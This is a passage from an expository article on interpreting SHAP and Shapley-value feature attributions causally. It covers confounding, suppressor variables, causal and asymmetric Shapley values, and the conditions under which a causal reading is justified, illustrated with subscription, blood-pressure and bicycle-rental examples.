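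In this example, the SHAP values for the economy can be read as causal effects. The economy is unrelated to the other features and to any hidden cause of renewal, so the model does not mix its effect with theirs.

### Repairing the estimate

When all the confounders are in the data, standard statistical methods can often remove their influence. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning to estimate the effect of ad spending on renewal. One model predicts ad spending from the possible confounders, and another predicts renewal from them. They then use a third model to test whether the unexplained part of ad spending predicts the unexplained part of renewal. The test correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

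The same method failed for discounts, where it estimated a large negative effect because it can't adjust for a need that nobody measured. In such cases the company has to create or find some randomness, for example by using a lottery to decide who is offered a discount.

Dillon and colleagues advise that, when in doubt, adjusting for another feature is generally safer than leaving it out. Adjusting for the wrong feature tends to hide or split a real effect, while failing to adjust for a needed one tends to produce a false effect. An important exception is a feature that is a common effect of two unrelated things. Adjusting for it can create an association between them, and prediction models routinely make this kind of adjustment.

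### A feature that only removes noise

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, and so does age, but age has no connection with the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a similar example. Write S for the part of a patient's blood pressure that comes from the disease and D for the part that comes from age, both measured from their averages. The model's two features are

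x₁ = S + D (blood pressure)

x₂ = D (age, expressed as the pressure it adds)

The target is S, so the perfect model is f = x₁ − x₂. With baselines that average zero, the SHAP formula for linear models gives the first feature a value of x₁ and the second a value of −x₂. If the disease adds 5 units and age adds 15, blood pressure gets a SHAP value of +20, age gets −15 and the output is 5.

Age is unrelated to the disease but gets a large value because it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. The −15 correctly accounts for age's contribution to the output, and it shows that entering a higher age with the same blood pressure lowers the output. But it isn't evidence about whether age causes the disease. If the patient were older, D would rise in both features and the output would stay at 5.

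Observational values don't solve the problem. If S and D are normally distributed with equal spread, knowing only a blood pressure of 20 gives an average output of 10, because half of the excess is likely to come from the disease. Knowing only the patient's age gives an average of zero. The Shapley values are ½(10) + ½(5) = 7.5 for blood pressure and ½(0) + ½(5 − 10) = −2.5 for age.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version. Their target is one of two classes, and only x₁ depends on it. Both features contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The interventional SHAP value of x₂ under the best linear model is

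φ₂ = −α × c × (s₁ / s₂) × x₂

where α is a positive scaling factor. Unless the noise is uncorrelated, the suppressor gets a nonzero value. It also does so under the observational value function, LIME and integrated gradients. In some settings its weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help.

Ablation tests can't reveal the problem either. Replacing a patient's age with the average makes the prediction worse, so age still appears important. One approach, called Pattern, gives the suppressor an attribution of zero because it uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the blood pressure example, age has no covariance with the output because the model has removed its influence.

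Whether SHAP is wrong here depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target. Someone debugging the model would reasonably call age important anyway, since deleting it would ruin the model. Readers who confuse the two meanings can misjudge a model. For example, Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex as evidence of ability, or using it to remove the influence of sex from another feature.

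The sign of a SHAP value is ambiguous for the same reason. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a diabetes model in which high values of one feature get negative Shapley values, as though they protected against the disease. A SHAP plot looks the same whether a negative value comes from a feature that lowers the risk or from a suppressor.

Suppressors also distort attributions in larger problems. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many popular methods on artificial data and found they performed poorly with suppressors present. Haufe and colleagues review later benchmarks, including brain scans with artificial lesions and texts balanced by gender. Newer versions of Pattern for nonlinear models have done better on some of these benchmarks.

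### Adding a causal graph

Another response is to tell the method how the features influence one another. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's formula but change the value function to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here the do-operator represents an intervention on the real-world feature rather than on the model's input. Setting a feature changes everything downstream of it in the causal graph but does not change its causes. An observational value function instead conditions on the feature's value, which updates the distributions of both, because an effect carries information about its cause.

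An earlier proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), keeps the observational value function but averages only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up symmetry, so two equally informative features can get different shares.

Bicycle rentals show how the results differ. Suppose a model predicts rentals from temperature alone, and each degree adds 100 rentals. The season influences temperature. One winter day is 2 degrees colder than the yearly average, when the season would normally make it 8 degrees colder. The model therefore predicts 200 fewer rentals than average.

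| Method | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | −200 |
| Causal Shapley values | −400 | +200 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | −800 | +600 |

Interventional SHAP assigns the season a value of zero because the model doesn't use it. If we set the season first, the expected temperature falls by 8 degrees and the prediction falls by 800. Setting the actual temperature then raises the prediction by 600. If we set the temperature first, the prediction falls by 200, and setting the season doesn't change it further. Causal Shapley values average the two orders, while asymmetric Shapley values use only the order that starts with the season. Temperature's value is negative when we compare the day with the whole year and positive when we compare it with other winter days.

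For this day, observational values would also be −400 and +200. Reversing the causal arrow while keeping the same data makes the feature the model uses the cause and the other feature its effect. The observational values stay the same, but the causal values become 0 and −200, because setting an effect doesn't change its cause. The right causal values therefore depend on the graph, which we can't always determine from the data alone.

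Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern in real rental data from Washington, D.C. They compared an October day with a December day, both at about 13 degrees Celsius and with similar predictions. Interventional SHAP gave almost the same explanation for both days, although 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. With causal Shapley values, both season and temperature received credit, and the explanations for the two days differed.

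Neither asymmetric nor causal Shapley values require a complete causal graph. Asymmetric values require only a partial causal ordering of the features. Causal Shapley values also require specifying whether the correlations within a group of features come from a shared cause or from the features influencing one another. With this extra information, they exclude credit for a correlation that comes only from a shared cause, whereas asymmetric values can include it.

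Even a rough ordering of the features can change an explanation. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, which leaves 1 in 495 of the possible orders. The average attribution for sex went from relatively small to the largest of any feature, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

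Asymmetric values can also be sensitive to the declared order of the features. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼ with no declared order. Declaring that the first feature comes before the second changes the values to 0 and ½, even if the first has no influence on the second.

For the blood pressure model, however, asymmetric Shapley values give an appealing answer. If age comes first, age gets 0 and blood pressure gets the full 5. Causal Shapley values still give age −7.5 because they also include the order in which blood pressure comes first.

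Newer methods try to learn the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with a standard causal discovery algorithm, then estimates how strongly the features affect one another. Bucur (2025) lists several other extensions. Any mistake in a learned graph carries over to the attributions computed from it.

Heskes and colleagues write in their discussion that each causal Shapley value aims to estimate a feature's total effect on the target. But the formula contains only the model's output, so the values can differ from that effect even if the causal graph is perfect. Suppose the subscription company adds a button that makes it easier to report bugs. The model would predict more renewals, and causal Shapley values would correctly describe that change in the prediction, even though customers would be no more likely to renew.

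### Do people over-read SHAP values?

There is good evidence that people trust explanations too much, but less evidence on how often they mistake explanations for causal effects. Heskes and colleagues warn that people often use explanation tools without understanding their limits, citing a 2020 study of data scientists by Kaur and others. Haufe and colleagues point to a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. In one, people tended to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

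Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. But a value near zero can also come from large effects that cancel out, as in the XNOR network. This example and the claims that Sarpong and Commey collected show that specialists make such mistakes too, though we can't infer from them how common the mistakes are.

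### When a causal reading is justified

The simplest way to justify a claim about how a feature affects the model's output is to change that feature and run the model again. SHAP values can suggest which features to try.

A claim about the world needs conditions on the data as well. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, studied a simpler quantity than SHAP: the average change in a model's output when one feature switches from 0 to 1 and the others keep their values. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, under four conditions:

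- The data include every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The model has learned the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
- Every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal graph, and none comes from effects that happen to cancel.

The subscription data do not meet the first condition because they leave out need. The blood pressure model does not meet the second because high blood pressure is an effect of the disease, and this makes age look like a cause.

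Cheng and colleagues show that when a cause is missing but has a stand-in among the features, such as one of its effects, the stand-in gets a nonzero average. Some features that are neither causes nor stand-ins may get one too. When a missing cause has no stand-in, they advise against any causal reading. Even under ideal conditions, the result identifies only direct causes, so a feature that affects the outcome only through other features in the model gets zero.

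Random assignment is more practical for most users. If the subscription company set its discounts by lottery, a customer's need could no longer influence the discount. The model would also have to leave out anything the discount changes, such as later usage, or SHAP would credit those features with part of the discount's effect. An accurate model's SHAP value for a 20% discount would then estimate how that discount changed the chance of renewal compared with the discounts in the background set. If discounts work better on some customers than on others, the value would still depend partly on other customers' features. The company could estimate the effect for this customer by changing only the discount and comparing the model's two predictions.
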